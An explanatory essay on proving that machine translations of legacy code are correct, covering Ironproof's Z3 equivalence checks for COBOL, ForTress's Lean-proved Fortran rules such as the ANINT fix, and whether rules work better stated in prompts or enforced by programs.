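An equivalence proof doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right test. Blain presented Ironproof in October 2026. It translates COBOL into Python with fixed rules and then tries to prove that the two programs agree. It turns both into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program from Microsoft Research that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Here the condition is that some output differs:

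there is an input x for which COBOL(x) ≠ Python(x)

If Z3 shows that no such x exists, Ironproof issues a certificate. If Z3 finds one, the programmer gets a counterexample.

Blain illustrates this with a tax calculation. The COBOL program charges 24% on incomes up to and including 191,950, and 32% above that. A Python version with `<` in place of `<=` charges 32% at exactly 191,950. Tests with incomes of 30,000, 75,000 and 150,000 all pass. Z3 found the boundary, where the COBOL program gives a tax of 46,068 and the Python version gives 61,424.

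Ironproof proved 606 of 2,345 programs equivalent to their translations. It reached no conclusion on another 1,563, mostly because they used files, databases or loops. In 540 of the 606 proofs, the program takes no input and does the same thing every time, so running both versions once would have been enough. Only 14 proofs cover a range of inputs that affects a proved result. On two public collections of business software, Ironproof could model just one of 712 paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code).

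The most serious weakness is that the formulas treat every number as exact and unlimited in size, so they ignore COBOL's truncation on storing. Suppose a program divides 10 by 3, stores the result in a field with two decimals, and then multiplies the stored number by 3:

| | After dividing | After multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the COBOL program | 10/3 | 10 |
| Formula for the Python program | 10/3 | 10 |
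| COBOL program | 3.33 | 9.99 |
| Python program with decimal numbers | 3.333333333333333333333333333 | 9.999999999999999999999999999 |

The two formulas agree, so a proof that the programs are equivalent would succeed, even though the programs give different results. The proof's logic is valid, but its formulas don't describe how the programs actually run.

Blain measured how often this happens by running proved programs with GnuCOBOL, a free COBOL compiler, and comparing the results with those of the Python translations. Of the 49 programs that could run from start to finish, 24 gave a different result from their translation for at least one variable that the proof covered. Truncation on storing was the main cause. These 49 were among the simplest programs in the collection, so the rate could be higher for ordinary business software. However, Blain ran the check in August 2026 and hasn't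 repeated it on the current version of Ironproof. Blain declares a financial interest in the tool, though this result counts against it.

The check also showed that in 13 of the 49 cases, the formulas matched the COBOL results but the Python file didn't, because running the file called an empty function. The proof covered other functions in the same file.

Ironproof also bases both formulas on the same interpretation of the COBOL source. If the tool misinterprets a COBOL statement, the error appears in the Python program and in both formulas, so Z3 finds no difference.

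### A proved rule for `ANINT`

ForTress, the Fortran-to-Python translator from Dai and colleagues, tries to prove each translation rule once, so that every program that uses the rule can benefit from the proof. A rule consists of the Fortran code it applies to, a guard that limits when it applies, and the Python code to write. A language model proposes the rules, but an ordinary program applies them, so the same Fortran code always produces the same Python code. If no rule fits, that program records the gap, and the model has to propose a new rule.

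The model writes the proofs in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and Lean checks them step by step. People then check that the formal descriptions match how Fortran, Python and the rules work, because a valid proof about the wrong rounding rule would be useless.

The first rule for `ANINT` replaced it with `np.round`, and the audit went like this:

1. The model stated the claim to prove, that the two functions agree on every number.
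2. It couldn't prove this, so it looked for a counterexample and found 5/2. Fortran's rule gives 3 and NumPy's gives 2.
3. Lean checked the proof that the claim is false. This is much stronger evidence than a failed attempt at a proof, which might only mean that the model wasn't clever enough.
4. The model proposed a new rule, which replaces `ANINT` with a function that works like this:

```python
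def anint(x):
    t = np.trunc(x)
    if abs(x - t) >= 0.5:
        return t + math.copysign(1.0, x)
    return t
```

5. Lean accepted a proof that the new calculation matches Fortran's rule for every real number.

The function first drops the fraction. If the fraction was at least one half, it then moves the result away from zero by 1. For 2.5, `t` is 2 and the result is 3. For −2.5, `t` is −2 and the result is −3.

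This works for all numbers. Any positive x equals n + f, where n is a whole number and f is at least 0 and less than 1. The function returns n if f is below 1/2 and n + 1 otherwise. Fortran's rule for positive x, floor(x + 1/2), gives the same result. The two also agree on negative numbers, because in both calculations the result for −x is the result for x with the sign reversed.

ForTress needs the guard because `ANINT` also accepts arrays and numbers of different precision, while this function takes a single number. ForTress may use the function only where the types match, and it inserts the same function in each of those places without calling a model again.

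A missing guard can also cause a silent error. Fortran's `a(1:n)` selects the first n items of an array, and the natural Python translation is `a[0:n]`. Both select three items when n is 3 and none when n is 0. But when n is −1, Fortran still selects nothing, while Python selects everything except the last item. The proof for this kind of rule therefore holds only if the selection stays within the array.

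ForTress built up 193 rules while translating parts of 15 scientific programs. Dai and colleagues divided the work of checking them into 188 records, of which 121 have a proof that the translation is correct. In 31 of these, a counterexample led to a correction before the proof succeeded, as with `ANINT`. Another 41 depend on extra conditions that the rule doesn't guarantee, such as the one about array selections. The other 67 records have no such proof, because the formal descriptions don't cover the behavior yet or the work is unfinished.

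Dai and colleagues estimate that model use for all 15 programs cost $960 with ForTress, including the proofs, compared with $1,721 when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Python code directly. Without the proofs, ForTress would have cost about $760. Most of the saving came from reusing rules. For 14 of the 15 programs, more than 90% of the types of rule needed also appeared in the other programs. The cost figures exclude about one person-week of human review. New software may need more new rules, since the researchers developed the system on these same 15 programs.

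ForTress's proofs use exact arithmetic, not floating point. In exact arithmetic, `floor(x + 0.5)` correctly translates `ANINT` for positive numbers, so such a proof could certify it for them, even though the real code would wrongly return 1 for 0.49999999999999994. The repaired function handles that input correctly because the subtraction `x - t` is exact in floating point, but the Lean proof doesn't establish this.

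For such details, ForTress relies on running the programs. One of its rules turns `(r-r0)**2` into a multiplication, because the Fortran compiler does the same and Python's `**` can give a result that differs in the last digit. The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic.

### Rules in prompts and rules in programs

The easiest way to use a known rule is to put it in the prompt, for example "`ANINT` rounds ties away from zero". This kind of information helps. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations*, from June 2026, tested Multisage, a system that adds descriptions of library functions, a summary of the program and some test cases to the prompt. In translations from C++ to Java, Multisage raised success rates to as much as 2.22 times those of a plain prompt, and small models gained the most.

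In one example, a C++ function checks that an ID consists of two capital letters and four digits. It calls `regex_match`, which requires the whole text to fit the pattern. StarCoder2 15B translated this with Java's `find`, which accepts a match anywhere in the text, so an ID such as "XAB12345" would pass. When the prompt included an explanation that `regex_match` requires a full match, the model correctly used Java's `matches`. The prompt also included a summary and a test case, so the explanation alone may not have been enough.

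A model can fail to follow a rule it has been given, as happened in PLSemanticsBench when the prompt redefined familiar operators. Dai and colleagues argue that notes and saved instructions have the same weakness, because a model may lose track of them in a long task or generate something else despite them. They don't measure how often this happens.

Even a small failure rate adds up over many calls. If a model follows the instruction about `ANINT` 99% of the time and a program calls the function 100 times, the chance that all 100 translations are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A reviewer would have to check every call to find the one or two that are wrong.

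A program that enforces the rule treats all 100 calls alike. If the rule is wrong, all 100 calls are wrong, but testing any one of them with 2.5 would reveal the mistake, and one correction would fix them all.

None of these studies directly compares stating a rule in a prompt with enforcing the same rule in a program. The repairs of Qwen's own translations come closest, with 29 successes for enforced rules and one for prompting, but those prompts didn't contain the rules. A fair experiment would take Dai and colleagues' 50 snippets with `ANINT` and `NINT`, add one sentence about rounding ties to the prompt, and count the mistakes again. My guess is that the added sentence would remove most of a strong model's mistakes, but not all.

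Enforcing a rule also requires knowing where it applies. Fortran programs normally declare the type of every variable, so ForTress can check its guards before the program runs. Python programs often omit these declarations, and `a % b` is a remainder if `a` is a number but inserts `b` into `a` if `a` is text. A translator that always replaced `%` with Java's `Math.floorMod` would be wrong when `a` is text, but a model can usually tell from the surrounding code which operation the programmer meant.

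For languages like Python, a team could let the model write the translation and use a simple program to check it against a list of known risks, such as a Python `round` that has become a Java `Math.round`. This would need no proofs and would work the same way every time. However, it would also flag harmless cases, where no value is ever exactly halfway between two integers, and it would miss any pair of functions missing from the list.
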